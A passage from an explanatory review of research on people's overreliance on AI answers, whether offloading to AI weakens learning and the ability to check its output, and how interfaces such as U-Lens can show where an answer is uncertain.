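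They also argue that because the advice was wrong, following it can't have been sensible delegation to a reliable tool. But whether it is sensible to trust an adviser depends on what a person could know at the time, and nobody had told the participants that the questions were chosen to defeat the AI. When Marcoccia and colleagues put the questions to three stronger models, all three failed the hardest one but often got the others right, so someone used to those models had some reason to expect correct answers. The results are strong evidence of overreliance but much weaker evidence that people were foolish to accept the advice.

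The drop in "I don't know" answers has a similar problem, because people with a film encyclopedia would also decline fewer questions, and rightly. The experiments had no group with a different source of advice, such as another person or a page of search results, so they can't show how much of the drop is specific to AI. Marcoccia and colleagues also didn't record whether participants looked anything up elsewhere. They note that nobody has yet tested whether the drop is as large when the AI is usually right.

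### Why users miss the cue to check

People who work out an answer themselves usually have some warning that it may be wrong. They hesitate, try a second approach, or notice that they are guessing. Users get none of these warnings when an AI gives them an answer in fluent prose, often with a reason attached. Shaw and Nave suggest that fluent, confident output makes people scrutinise it less and weakens the doubt that would normally make them stop and think. Marcoccia and colleagues add that a search engine may return sources that disagree, whereas a chatbot gives a single answer.

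This is plausible, but neither group of researchers varied how fluent the answers were. Marcoccia and colleagues list two other possible explanations, that people trust the AI or that having an answer ready makes it feel easier to commit to one. An experiment could help separate these explanations by presenting the same wrong answer in polished and in clumsy wording.

There is better evidence that AI makes people worse at judging their own performance. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, the chatbot was wrong about half the time. People with access to it got about 51% right, averaged across the two kinds of question, compared with 46% for people working alone. Their confidence was 12 points higher, at 77% compared with 65%. Confidence was not reliably lower among people who had received more wrong answers. It still had some value as a warning, since in the third experiment people were more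 often right on the questions they felt surer about.

Whether people become overconfident or underconfident seems to depend on which part of the work they hand over. In *Accurate but Not Confident or Confident but Not Accurate?*, Cheatle and Banks (2026) had people make diagnostic decisions with different amounts of help. Confidence matched accuracy best among those who had no help. People who received help with the judgement became overconfident, while those who received help with both memory and judgement became underconfident. Either error can lead someone to accept a wrong answer, because overconfident people see no need to check and underconfident people may defer to the AI even when their own answer is right. Cheatle and Banks note that underconfidence is a known cause of automation bias.

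Koch (2026) reviews earlier research in *Beyond the Steeper Curve* and similarly concludes that AI can improve what people produce while making them worse at judging how well they did, and that it can shrink the usual difference in confidence between skilled and unskilled people. If so, asking users how sure they are would be a poor way to decide who needs to check. *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025) reports that confidence also depends partly on what people already believed about themselves and about the AI's reliability.

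Users can also overestimate how much time AI saves them. Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *The efficiency-gain illusion*, studied 2,691 people on 24 simple tasks, such as adding 27 and 56 or naming an Olympic medalist. One group, asked only whether they would prefer to do each task alone or with AI, chose AI for 33% of tasks. Another group did the tasks and used AI for 47%. In a further experiment, people expected AI to save an average of 56 seconds per task, but it saved only about 7.5, a difference small enough to be due to chance. On the easier tasks, AI made people about ten seconds slower, mainly because of the time they spent writing prompts.

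The predictions and the behaviour came from different people, so the study doesn't show that any individual misjudged their own use. Stating a preference is also not quite the same as making a forecast. The time estimates are stronger evidence of misjudgment, because people predicted accurately how long the tasks would take without AI but were badly wrong about how long they would take with it.

That error distorts the decision about whether to check. Someone who believes AI saved them 56 seconds might spend 20 seconds checking the answer. If it actually saved 7.5 seconds, the check makes using AI slower than doing the task by hand. For tasks this small, people who don't want to rely on an unchecked answer are often better off not using AI.

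Using AI didn't correct the mistake, at least within one session. Yu and colleagues assigned some people to do two tasks with AI and others to do them alone, then let everyone choose whether to use AI for the next tasks. Those who had used AI chose it for 44.5% of these tasks, compared with 27.7% for those who had worked alone. They were also more inclined to believe that AI was faster. In Risko and Gilbert's account, people offload because of what they believe about a tool, but here using the tool seems to have shaped those beliefs.

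### Surrender or justified trust

Shaw and Nave accept that surrender is "not inherently irrational," because deferring to a better judge can be the best choice. Suppose an AI is right on 95% of yes-or-no questions, a user is right on 80%, and their errors are independent. They disagree on 23% of all questions, with the AI right on 19% and the user right on 4%. The AI is therefore right in about 83% of disagreements, and a user who can't look anything up should follow it even against their own opinion. That user would accept all of the AI's errors. An experimenter who looked only at those errors would see complete surrender, though the user had raised their accuracy from 80% to 95%.

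Research on advice strengthens this objection. Marcoccia and colleagues cite a review which found that people usually move only about a third of the way towards an adviser's opinion, even when averaging the two would be more accurate. University of Milano-Bicocca's *AI gives us access to plenty of advice* describes an experiment in which people improved after receiving advice, but less than they could have, because they took too little account of differences between advisers. People who habitually undervalue advice may do better by deferring more.

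If the AI in the example were right only half the time, the user would be right in 80% of disagreements and should stop following it. Justified trust therefore depends on evidence that the AI is reliable on the kind of question being asked. For example, a chatbot may be excellent at answering questions about film plots but poor at identifying the colour of a turtle.

The objection also relies on the assumption that a person must choose between the AI's answer and their own. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, the AI was right about half the time and people working alone were right 46% of the time, so copying every answer would not have lowered their accuracy on average. But they could also have checked the AI's answers. If the ball costs 10 cents and the bat costs $1 more, the two cost $1.20 together, which takes a few seconds to work out. Accepting an answer is hard to defend when checking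 it is that quick, even if the AI is more accurate than the person. Where a check would take an hour and little is at stake, accepting the answer is the better choice under the break-even rule.

Researchers can't distinguish cognitive offloading from uncritical acceptance by counting only how often people follow wrong answers. They would need to vary the conditions that ought to affect a person's trust and see whether the person's behaviour changes in response.

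| What researchers vary | If trust is justified | If people surrender |
|---|---|---|
| The AI's accuracy, which participants know or can learn | People follow a more accurate AI more often | They follow both about equally |
| How easy an error is to notice | People reject obvious errors more often than hidden ones | They accept both about equally |
| The time a check takes | People check more when checking is quick | They rarely check at all |
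| The loss from a wrong answer | People check more when the loss is large | They check no more than before |

The AIs tested should include one that is right 95% or 99% of the time, since people encounter such systems in practice. Participants also need a real way to check the answers, and the researchers need to record whether they use it. Including questions the AI answers correctly would show whether people who reject its errors can tell right answers from wrong ones or simply reject everything. Another group could receive the same answers from a human adviser, to show whether people defer to AI in particular.

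Existing experiments cover parts of this. Without incentives or feedback, Shaw and Nave's participants followed 88% of correct answers and 80% of wrong ones, close to the surrender column. With both incentives and feedback, they followed 92% of correct answers and 58% of wrong ones, so they could spot many of the errors once they had a reason to try. Marcoccia and colleagues' participants also asked for less advice when they could lose money.

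Researchers would also want to know what each participant would have answered without the AI, because otherwise they could mistake agreement for deference. They could ask participants for an answer before showing them the AI's, but this might make people think harder than they normally do. Comparing these participants with a second group that sees the AI's answer straight away would show how much difference asking first makes.

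## Whether offloading weakens the ability to check

Most of the experiments on uncritical acceptance lasted a single session, so researchers could treat each person's ability to spot errors as fixed. Someone who hands the same work to an AI every day for a year may become worse at judging that work. Each check would then find fewer errors (a lower *d* in the break-even rule) and might take longer (a higher *c*).

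### Four meanings of atrophy

People often call this worry atrophy, a word that covers at least four different claims:

- A person never acquires a skill, because an AI does the practice. A student who has a chatbot solve every equation may not learn to solve one.
- A person loses a skill they once had. An accountant who hasn't prepared a tax return by hand for ten years may have forgotten how.
- A person still has the skill but makes less effort, or gives up sooner, when the AI is unavailable.
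- A person loses some basic mental capacity, such as selective attention or working memory, which holds information in mind while the person uses it.

Strictly speaking, cognitive atrophy is the loss of a skill through disuse, so only the accountant has it. The difference matters because the student needs teaching, the accountant needs a refresher course, and the person who gives up needs a reason to carry on.

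In *Is AI making us stupid?* (2026), Cash, Kelly and colleagues distinguish skills, which people learn through practice, from the basic capacities that all skills depend on. They think that people who hand over their practice to AI will almost certainly fail to acquire the skill, and that worries about losing existing skills are well founded. They are much less sure that AI will erode basic capacities. The evidence supports their claim about learning, but the evidence that people lose existing skills is weaker than their summary suggests.

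### Skills never acquired

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports a field experiment with nearly a thousand students at a high school in Turkey. In each of four 90-minute mathematics sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, then the students worked on practice problems and took an exam without notes or devices. Each exam problem closely resembled one of the practice problems.

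The classes differed only in what students could use during the practice period. Some had their books and notes. Others had GPT Base, a chat interface to OpenAI's GPT-4 that worked much like ChatGPT. A third group had GPT Tutor, which ran on the same model but had instructions to give hints and never the full solution. The next table gives the estimated scores out of 100.

| Group | Practice problems | Exam without help |
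|---|---|---|
| Books and notes | 28.4 | 32.1 |
| GPT Base | 42.1 | 26.7 |
| GPT Tutor | 64.5 | 31.7 |

GPT Base raised practice scores by 48% but lowered exam scores by 17%, though the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 30%. GPT Tutor more than doubled practice scores and left exam scores practically unchanged, so it prevented the harm but didn't improve learning.

GPT Tutor also had the correct solutions and a list of common mistakes, which teachers had written for each problem, so the experiment can't show for certain whether the hints or the better information protected the students. Bastani and colleagues think the hints mattered more, because GPT Base's reasoning errors on a practice problem did not noticeably affect students' scores on the matching exam problem.

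The practice scores also suggest that students did not check GPT Base's answers carefully. When the researchers asked it "What is the answer?", as students most often did, it was right only 51% of the time. Its arithmetic errors lowered students' practice scores about as much as its reasoning errors did, although high-school students should find arithmetic errors easier to catch. Bastani and colleagues conclude that the students were simply copying. Students with GPT Base also didn't realise they had learned less, and those with GPT Tutor thought they had done better on the exam when they hadn't.

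Adults learning on the job can have the same problem. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 programmers to complete two tasks with Trio, a package of ready-made code that helps Python programs do several things at once. All knew Python, but none had used Trio. Half had access to an AI assistant that could write correct code for both tasks. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

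The AI group scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz. Shen and Tamkin give the difference as 17%, although 4.15 points is closer to 15% of the total. The AI group wasn't significantly faster either, partly because some people spent up to 11 minutes writing to the assistant. The gap was largest on questions about debugging (finding and fixing errors in code). Shen and Tamkin attribute this to the group without AI running into more errors and having to fix them. Debugging is also the skill a programmer most needs to check an AI's code.

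Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users by how they had worked.

| How people used the AI | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had it find and fix errors again and again | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
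| Asked for code together with an explanation | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Had it write the code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

These groups are tiny, and people chose their own way of working. Programmers who wanted to understand Trio probably asked more questions and would have learned more anyway. Still, people who had the AI write their code could do well on the quiz if they then asked about it.

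Both experiments tested people right after they had practised. They show that people learned less from one session, but not how much of the difference would remain after months of further practice.

### Skills that decay

The most discussed evidence that people lose established skills comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Cash and colleagues describe a 2025 study, by Budzyń and colleagues, of doctors whose clinics introduced an AI detection tool. In the three months before the tool arrived, the doctors found adenomas in about 28.4% of patients. In the next three months, they had the tool for only some examinations, and in those without it they found adenomas in 22.4% of patients, about a fifth fewer.

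According to Cash and colleagues, the later examinations were randomly assigned to be done with or without AI. That makes them comparable with each other, but not with the earlier examinations. The fall from 28.4% to 22.4% happened from one period to the next, and other things may also have changed in that time.

Margondai and colleagues list the objections that other doctors have published. The patients in the two periods differed in ways that affect how many adenomas there are to find. The study included only 19 doctors and didn't report how long they spent looking. Neither the number of adenomas found per examination nor the detection of advanced growths fell significantly, which would be odd if the doctors had become less skilled. An earlier randomised trial also found that this kind of AI didn't improve detection. That makes it less obvious why doctors would come to depend on it, though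 people can depend on a tool that doesn't help them.

Even if the decline is real, the doctors may still be just as able to recognise an adenoma but look less carefully when the software that usually points out suspicious spots is switched off. Three months is a short time to lose a skill they have practised for years. To test this, researchers could ask the doctors to examine recorded images as carefully as possible. If they did as well as before, the decline would be due to reduced effort rather than lost skill.

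The evidence from aviation goes back further. Margondai and colleagues cite research on airline pilots in which automation left manual flying skills largely intact but weakened the ability to keep track of the situation, diagnose a failure and decide what to do next. Bainbridge had warned that supervisors need these skills. This is a reason to expect a similar effect from AI, but flying an aircraft isn't much like reading a report, so we can't infer how quickly an analyst's judgement would fade.

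Cash and colleagues leave open how well someone must have learned a skill before it is safe to hand over, and how often they would need refresher training to keep it.

### Effort and persistence

Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, tested whether people give up sooner after using AI. They recruited 1,222 people online for three randomised experiments of about 15 minutes each. Participants worked on a series of problems, and those in the AI group had OpenAI's GPT-5 in a sidebar. It already had the solutions, so participants could get one just by typing "answer?". Then the sidebar disappeared without warning, and everyone worked on the last three problems alone. They could skip any problem, and neither a skip nor a wrong answer affected their pay.

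| Last three problems | People analysed | Solved (AI group / control group) | Skipped (AI group / control group) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 57% / 74% | 20% / 11% |
| Fractions, with a test beforehand | 585 | 71% / 77% | 10% / 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 168 | 76% / 89% | 8% / 1% |

The first experiment exaggerates the effect. Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but the weakest members of the AI group could get those answers from the assistant. Together with an attention check, this removed 26% of the control group and only 3% of the AI group, so more people who struggled with fractions remained in the AI group. In the second experiment, they instead excluded people based on a test everyone took before using AI. The gap in problems solved shrank from 17 percentage points to 6, and the difference in skipping was small enough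 to be due to chance.

The evidence that AI reduces persistence therefore comes mainly from the reading experiment, the smallest of the three. There is stronger evidence that people solve fewer problems after using it, since this effect appeared in all three experiments.

In the second experiment, the 61% of the AI group who said they had mainly asked for answers solved 65% of the last three problems and skipped 13%. Those who asked for hints or clarification solved 76% and skipped 5%, about the same as the control group. This fits the results from Turkey, but people chose how to use the assistant. The 12% who said they hadn't used it solved 89%, compared with 77% in the control group, although neither had help. AI can hardly explain that difference, so these people were probably more able or more determined to begin with, even though the groups had similar scores on the earlier test.

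Liu and colleagues suggest two reasons why people might give up sooner. Someone who has just received several answers in seconds may find that working alone feels slower and harder than before. People who haven't solved any problems themselves also don't find out what they can do. Neither explanation involves forgetting. The participants had presumably learned fractions at school and are unlikely to have forgotten them after fifteen minutes with a chatbot. The control group had also just practised on a dozen similar problems.

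Liu and colleagues don't know whether the effect lasts for hours or days. They cite a randomised trial by Barcaui in which undergraduates who had used AI for their coursework did worse later, which suggests that gaps in knowledge can last. Persistence may recover more quickly.

Margondai and colleagues summarise a survey of 319 knowledge workers, who described 936 occasions on which they had used generative AI. Workers who had more confidence in the AI reported less critical thinking. The survey can show how people remember approaching particular tasks, but it didn't test whether they had become worse at thinking critically. The experiment by Grinschgl and colleagues also suggests that people don't always report their own offloading accurately.

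### Basic mental capacities

Cash and colleagues doubt that AI will erode basic capacities, because those capacities are hard to change. People who practise a memory exercise get better at that exercise but hardly improve at other tasks. If deliberate training doesn't expand working memory, they reason, neglecting one kind of task may not shrink it. The inference is plausible but not very strong, since something that is hard to improve may still be easy to damage. Schooling seems to raise basic abilities a little, and Cash and colleagues leave open whether years of offloading, especially in childhood, could lower them.

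The study most often cited on the other side is an experiment by Kosmyna and colleagues at MIT, who recorded electrical activity in the brain (EEG) while people wrote essays. According to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues, 2026), 54 adults wrote essays in three 20-minute sessions over four months, using either a language model, a search engine or no help. Activity in different parts of the brain was less closely connected in those who used the language model. In the first session, according to Margondai and colleagues, 83% of the language model users could not quote accurately from the essay they had just written.

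People who let a chatbot write for them do less of the work, so lower brain activity while they use it is unsurprising and doesn't show that their abilities have weakened. Only the study's final session, in which 18 volunteers switched conditions, provides evidence about what happens after people stop using AI. Those who had used the language model reportedly remained less engaged when they wrote without it. That is too few people to support a general conclusion, and other researchers have published a critique of the study's analysis and reporting. Jolakoski and colleagues conclude that the study doesn't establish any lasting damage to the brain.

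Gerlich's 2025 study, which Margondai and colleagues also discuss, found that people who used AI tools more did worse on measures of critical thinking, especially if they were young. The statistics were consistent with offloading as the link between AI use and lower scores. But a correlation can't show which came first, and people who dislike thinking hard may be more drawn to AI.

Following people over time helps somewhat. People who habitually used GPS had worse spatial memory, and it declined faster over three years. Here too, people who were starting to have trouble finding their way might have relied more on the device. The largest body of evidence, a meta-analysis of 57 studies with more than 400,000 older adults, points in the opposite direction. It found that those who used digital technology had a substantially lower risk of cognitive impairment. That is also a correlation, and people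 whose memory is failing may stop using computers. Neither result shows what generative AI does to working memory or attention.

### When AI helps people learn

Calculators once caused similar worries. Margondai and colleagues cite two meta-analyses, of 79 and 54 classroom studies, in which students who used calculators became better at calculation and problem-solving.

Osano accepts that people's mental arithmetic got worse but argues that calculators were otherwise safe because schools taught the basics first and calculators couldn't do the rest of mathematics. Students still had to set up the problem, construct the proof and explain the result. A generative AI system attempts all of these tasks and doesn't indicate where its competence ends. Calculators also make so few mistakes that their users have little need to catch them. Osano's argument shows that the history of calculators doesn't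 settle whether offloading to AI weakens the ability to check, but it isn't evidence that AI will be worse than calculators were.

Some experiments with AI have also found benefits. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay about it. Students could use AI in only half the sessions. On a test without AI immediately afterwards, those who had been allowed to use it scored 6.7 percentage points higher than the others, who averaged 56.3%. A week later they were still 5.1 points ahead, and the essays they then wrote without help were clearer and more relevant to the question.

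The gain of 6.7 points is small, about a third of one question on a five-question test. Some students with AI access also broke the rules during the first test, although Contractor and Reyes estimate that this explains only a modest part of the difference. But the result still held a week later, which makes it stronger in that respect than the experiments that tested people immediately.

One likely reason AI helped these students but harmed the ones in Turkey is that it did different work for them. In Turkey, GPT Base could solve the kind of problem that would be on the exam. Contractor and Reyes's students could have AI draft their essay, but then had to answer questions about the topic. They spent 12% less time writing than the control group and 10% more time reading and searching. Those who used AI mainly to explain things kept their gains in test scores a week later, while those who had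 it write for them lost the improvement in essay quality as soon as they had to write alone. The two experiments also differed in the students' age, the subject and the tool, so this explanation is only a reasonable guess.

AI can reduce effort and improve a skill at the same time. Cash and colleagues mention preliminary research by Lira and colleagues in which people who used AI's writing as an example to imitate later wrote better without it. A good example may keep a learner from practising mistakes. If the result holds up, a drop in effort doesn't prove that someone is learning less.

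### Finding errors in AI-assisted code

Nearly all these studies measured how well people do a task without AI. Checking someone else's work is a different task, and a person might do one badly and the other well. *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (Oertel, Klünder and Hebig, November 2026) is the closest direct test, an experiment with 35 students, academics and professional programmers.

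Each participant wrote one short program alone and another with an AI chatbot, and read the description of a third without writing it. Both finished programs had to pass a set of tests. The researchers then secretly put four errors into each, such as a plus sign changed to a minus, and five into a ready-made version of the third program. Participants learned only then that they would have to search for errors.

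| | Program they wrote alone | Program they made with AI | Program they had never seen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors found | 88.5% | 80% | 66.9% |
| Average search time | 2 min 3 s | 2 min 33 s | 4 min 8 s |
| False alarms, as a share of all lines marked | 2.4% | 3.4% | 12.7% |

People were slower and less thorough with the AI-assisted program than with their own, but did much better than with an unfamiliar one. After adjusting for differences between people and tasks, Oertel and colleagues found that each error took 41.6 seconds to find in AI-assisted code and 32.5 seconds in self-written code. That difference only just meets the usual threshold for statistical significance.

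The same people searched both programs in one session, so a loss of programming skill can't explain the gap. They knew one program less well because they hadn't written all of it, much as Bainbridge's operators might not know the current state of their plant. Programmers can make up for this by spending more time on the code in question, which is a different remedy from the one for a lost skill.

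AI still saved about ten minutes of programming per task and added only half a minute to the search for errors. When each program had four errors, people missed on average about a third of an error more in the AI-assisted one. Using AI would therefore save time overall unless each extra missed error wasted more than about 28 minutes. With only one error per program, that break-even point would be almost two hours. Errors in important software can easily take longer than that to fix, but for a small script the extra risk hardly matters.

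The experiment may not reflect how people find an AI's own mistakes. Participants had seen a working program, and said they found 59% of the errors in their own code and 34% of those in the AI-assisted code by remembering what used to be there. An AI's own mistake is already in the version the user remembers, so to find it the user has to work out what the code should do.

Participants also didn't use the ten minutes they saved to check more carefully. They ran their programs and tests about as often in both conditions, and ten said they had looked over the AI's code only superficially. People who use agents may understand even less. Oertel and colleagues cite an experiment in which students who built a website with a coding agent could answer far fewer questions about their own code than students who had used a chatbot.

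### The loop between offloading and checking

These effects could reinforce each other. A user who hands over work gets less practice and becomes worse at spotting errors. The user then notices fewer errors, so the AI seems more reliable and the user hands over more work. Oertel and colleagues also cite a survey of 299 science and engineering students, in which the researchers call a similar process a "cognitive debt cycle."

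The break-even rule shows how the loop could lead someone to stop checking. Suppose that 2% of the analyst's claims are wrong, that a wrong one wastes 200 minutes, and that a two-minute check finds 80% of errors. Each check saves 3.2 minutes on average, so it is worth making. After a year of leaving the research to AI, the analyst needs three minutes per check and finds only 70% of errors. A check now saves 2.8 minutes on average but takes three, so the analyst stops checking and loses the remaining practice. Each decision was reasonable under the rule, which covers only the error that a check might catch and leaves out what the analyst learns by checking.

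Researchers have measured some parts of this loop much better than others.

| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| People who hand over work get less practice | Measured: Shen and Tamkin's AI group met fewer errors and spent less time coding |
| With less practice, people learn a new skill less well | Measured in randomised experiments, mostly on the same day; the effect depends on how people use AI |
| With less practice, people lose an established skill | Contested data from colonoscopy, and research on pilots |
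| People with weaker skills miss more of an AI's errors | Indirect: in Oertel's experiment, people who rated their programming ability higher found errors faster |
| People who miss more errors hand over more work | Assumed |

Yu and colleagues found that people who had just used AI were more likely to choose it for the next task, but a few minutes of use can't have weakened their skills much. None of the experiments followed people through months of offloading and then tested how well they caught an AI's mistakes.

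*AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (Hümmer, Durner and colleagues, 2026) comes closest in length, with three surveys of students and staff at a German university campus over about six months. The share who used AI daily rose from 52% to 96%, and participants became less confident that they could prove their answers correct on the harder problems. But each survey had only 21 to 36 respondents, some of whom joined or left between surveys, and there was no comparison group. People usually find it harder to prove answers to hard problems, with or without AI, so the study can't show that AI use weakened anyone's ability to check.

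Jolakoski and colleagues model a wider version of the loop mathematically. Their model has two quantities, people's ability to reason about new problems and their stock of acquired knowledge. Each affects how the other changes, and AI can strengthen or weaken these effects. When reasoning contributes too little to knowledge, the stable state in which people retain both can disappear. A gradual increase in offloading could then lead to a sudden collapse instead of a slow decline. With other settings, AI improves human abilities. These results follow from the model's assumptions, and Jolakoski and colleagues call irreversible decline "a modeling hypothesis and an open empirical question."

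People can also interrupt the loop. Seven of Oertel's participants said they avoided AI for hobby projects or when they wanted to learn something, and another seven asked it for smaller pieces of code so they could follow what it did. Tools can help too, as GPT Tutor did by withholding solutions. Checking may also be useful practice, so someone who examines AI output closely could still learn much of what doing the work would have taught them. Two programmers in Shen and Tamkin's study had AI write their code and then asked it questions until they understood the code. They had the highest quiz scores among the AI users, but two people are far too few to establish that checking builds skill.

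Osano advises students to learn to do the work themselves before delegating it. An experienced analyst who delegates research already knows enough to notice errors, but a beginner who delegates from the first day may never gain that knowledge. Osano doesn't claim to know whether students must learn in this order. Mathematicians have always learned to judge proofs by constructing them, but until recently they had no other way to learn.

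## Showing users where an answer is uncertain

Gemini has a standing footnote warning that an answer may be wrong, but it doesn't mark which part. Uncertainty is externalised when doubt about an output is shown in the output itself or in the interface, so that users don't have to work out where it lies. Examples include a coloured sentence, a percentage beside a figure and the reply "I couldn't find this". Such displays can help people who are poor at spotting errors, since someone who would never suspect a wrong date can still look it up once a system has marked it. They can also help the analyst with 200 claims and only forty minutes choose which twenty to check.

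### Calibration and discrimination

Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and the actual share of correct answers. A system is perfectly calibrated if, for every confidence level *x* that it states,

P(correct | stated confidence = *x*) = *x*

So 90% of the claims it marks "90% sure" are correct, and 60% of those it marks "60% sure". To measure how far a system falls short, researchers usually sort its claims into groups with similar stated confidence and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

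calibration error = Σ (claims in group ÷ all claims) × |share correct − stated confidence|

Discrimination is the ability to rank wrong claims as less certain than right ones. The usual measure, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong claim has a lower confidence score than a randomly chosen right one, with ties counting as half. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is a perfect ranking.

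A system can do well on one measure and badly on the other. Suppose two assistants each give the analyst 200 claims, four of which are wrong.

| Assistant | Stated confidence | Claims | Correct | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 98% | 200 | 196 | 98% |
| B | 90% | 180 | 179 | 99.4% |
| B | 60% | 20 | 17 | 85% |

Assistant A has a calibration error of zero and an AUROC of 0.5. Its scores are accurate but useless for choosing what to check, because every claim has the same score. Assistant B is badly calibrated, with scores that are too low by an average of 11 percentage points. But its AUROC is 0.83, and three of the four errors are among the twenty claims with the lowest scores, so an analyst who can make twenty checks should prefer B.

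Calibration matters more when the number of checks isn't fixed and the analyst must decide whether a particular claim is worth checking. Taken literally, B's 60% means a 40% chance of error, so by the break-even rule a two-minute check is worthwhile if an error would waste more than about six minutes. The real chance of error is 15%, which raises the threshold to about 17 minutes.

Poor calibration is also easier to repair. The analyst could learn from a record of past checks that the claims B marks "60%" are right 85% of the time. Relabelling wouldn't help with A, because nothing distinguishes its claims from one another.

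### What flags are worth

Twenty randomly chosen claims contain, on average, 0.4 of the four errors. If each check has a 0.8 chance of catching an error in the claim being checked, checking those twenty finds an average of 0.32 errors. Twenty checks on the claims that B marks as doubtful find an average of 2.4. Each set of checks takes forty minutes, so the time per error found falls from 125 minutes to about 17.

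Flags also affect whether unflagged claims are worth checking. Only one of the other 180 claims is wrong, so by the break-even rule, checking one is worthwhile only if an error in it would waste more than 450 minutes. The analyst should therefore leave nearly all of them unchecked.

A reader may notice an error without looking anything up, so leaving a claim unchecked is different from leaving it unread. Suppose the analyst notices 30% of errors this way in text they read, and none in text they skip. The next table gives the average number of errors, out of four, that the analyst finds with twenty checks.

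| | Reads the unchecked claims | Skips the unchecked claims |
|---|---|---|
| No flags, random checks | 1.4 | 0.3 |
| Flags on three of the four errors | 2.7 | 2.4 |
| Flags on one of the four errors | 1.7 | 0.8 |

Unless flags are good, they help only an analyst who also reads the rest of the answer. In this example, an analyst who reads only what poor flags mark finds 0.8 of the four errors, compared with 1.4 for one who reads everything without flags. The flags would have to cover at least 1.75 of the errors on average for the first analyst to do as well as the second.

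The analyst can't easily tell how good the flags are, because an error that is neither flagged nor read usually goes unnoticed. Checking a few unflagged claims at random would help, but slowly. By the rule of three used earlier, the analyst would need about 300 error-free checks to be 95% confident that less than 1% of unflagged claims are wrong. At three checks a day, that would take 100 working days.

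### Where the signals come from

The most familiar display is a number, such as "85% confident". *U-Lens* (Mei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reviews several ways of producing one. The simplest is to ask the model how sure it is. Another uses the probabilities that a language model assigns, as it writes, to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). If it gives "1983" a probability of 0.4 and "1984" 0.35, the date is doubtful. But a low probability can also mean only that there were several good ways to phrase the sentence.

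A third method is to ask the same question repeatedly and see how often the answers agree. If seven answers out of ten give the same year, the system can report 70%. Researchers often group the answers by meaning first, so that two wordings of the same answer don't count as a disagreement. Repeating the question takes more computing time, and the method fails when a model makes the same mistake every time. Some researchers also look for signs of uncertainty in the model's internal activity.

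Highlighting attaches such scores to particular passages. The designer has to decide how much text each highlight should cover. A marked sentence about someone's early career may contain a city, an employer and a date, and the reader can't tell which is in doubt. Marking a single word is more precise, but it can't show that two statements contradict each other.

Linked evidence mainly makes checking faster. The system searches for documents before or after it writes an answer and attaches them to the claims they seem to support. If links cut the analyst's checks from two minutes to one, the analyst could check forty random claims in forty minutes and would find 0.64 errors on average. That is twice as many as without links, but far fewer than the 2.4 found with B's flags. A missing link can also serve as a flag. But Mei and colleagues point out that citations may support each concept in a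 sentence while leaving it unclear how those concepts are related.

A system can also decline to answer when its confidence falls below a threshold. The user then has to find the missing information instead of checking a claim. If assistant B withheld its 20 least certain claims, it would remove 3 errors and 17 correct claims. Whether this helps the user depends on how much work it takes to find those 17 facts another way. Systems can also express doubt in words, though readers interpret "probably" differently.

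### How U-Lens works

Mei and colleagues first watched 12 daily AI users read AI-written biographies, accounts of events and scientific explanations. The readers were suspicious of exact dates, names and numbers, but also of vague wording. They let a doubt go if it hardly affected their understanding or would take a long time to resolve, and several wanted to see the most doubtful parts first.

The researchers then built U-Lens, which highlights doubtful words, sentences and longer passages, along with statements that seem inconsistent with each other. A side panel lists these, with the most doubtful first. Clicking one opens a card that explains what might be wrong, what evidence would help and what the reader could do next, such as search the web or ask another model.

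The scores for words, sentences and passages come from a formula that combines six measurements, four based on token probabilities and two on length. To fit the formula, the researchers had Qwen3-8B, a small open model, write 150 texts, which they split into 7,059 items. GPT-5.4 then used web searches to judge whether each item was supported. The score for a clash between statements comes instead from a language model's confidence that the clash exists.

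Mei and colleagues call their formula a calibrator, but they chose it for how well it separates supported from unsupported items. Its AUROC was 0.79 on texts held out from each round of fitting. They gave the two groups equal total weight, regardless of which was more common, so a score of 0.3 doesn't mean that 30% of such items are wrong, but U-Lens only needs the scores to rank items.

A score this good would be moderately useful to the analyst. If the scores followed the normal curves of signal detection theory, the twenty most doubtful claims would include about 1.7 of the four errors, and checking them would find about 1.4. That is no better than the table's result for someone who reads everything without flags, so the analyst would benefit only by going on to read the rest. Assistant B's AUROC is only slightly higher, at 0.83, yet its flags cover three errors. This is possible because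 AUROC summarises the whole ranking, while the analyst uses only the top tenth.

### What the U-Lens experiment found

Eighteen people aged 18 to 26 took part in the main experiment. Each reviewed two AI-written texts as if preparing background material for a teammate. They used U-Lens for one text and a simpler display for the other, which labelled every sentence as having low, medium or high support. The labels used the same scoring formula as U-Lens, and the researchers varied which display came first.

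Participants had to make exactly five checks per text. For each check, they could open a Wikipedia page, ask the model that wrote the text, ask a different model, put off judgement, or rely on their own knowledge. They then wrote a note telling the teammate what they had checked and what was still uncertain.

| | U-Lens | Sentence labels |
|---|---|---|
| Checks spent on text with no error (of five) | 0.13 | 1.75 |
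| Correct verdicts on checked items | 72.5% | 62.5% |
| Total time | 22.3 min | 28.8 min |
| Quality of the note (out of 5) | 3.59 | 2.75 |
| Reported mental demand (out of 7) | 3.94 | 5.56 |

Chance could explain the difference in correct verdicts, but it is unlikely to explain the others. The average of 0.13 wasted checks can't include all 18 participants, because two wasted checks among them would give 0.11 and three would give 0.17. Two among 16 people would round to 0.13, so the researchers apparently left two participants out of this calculation.

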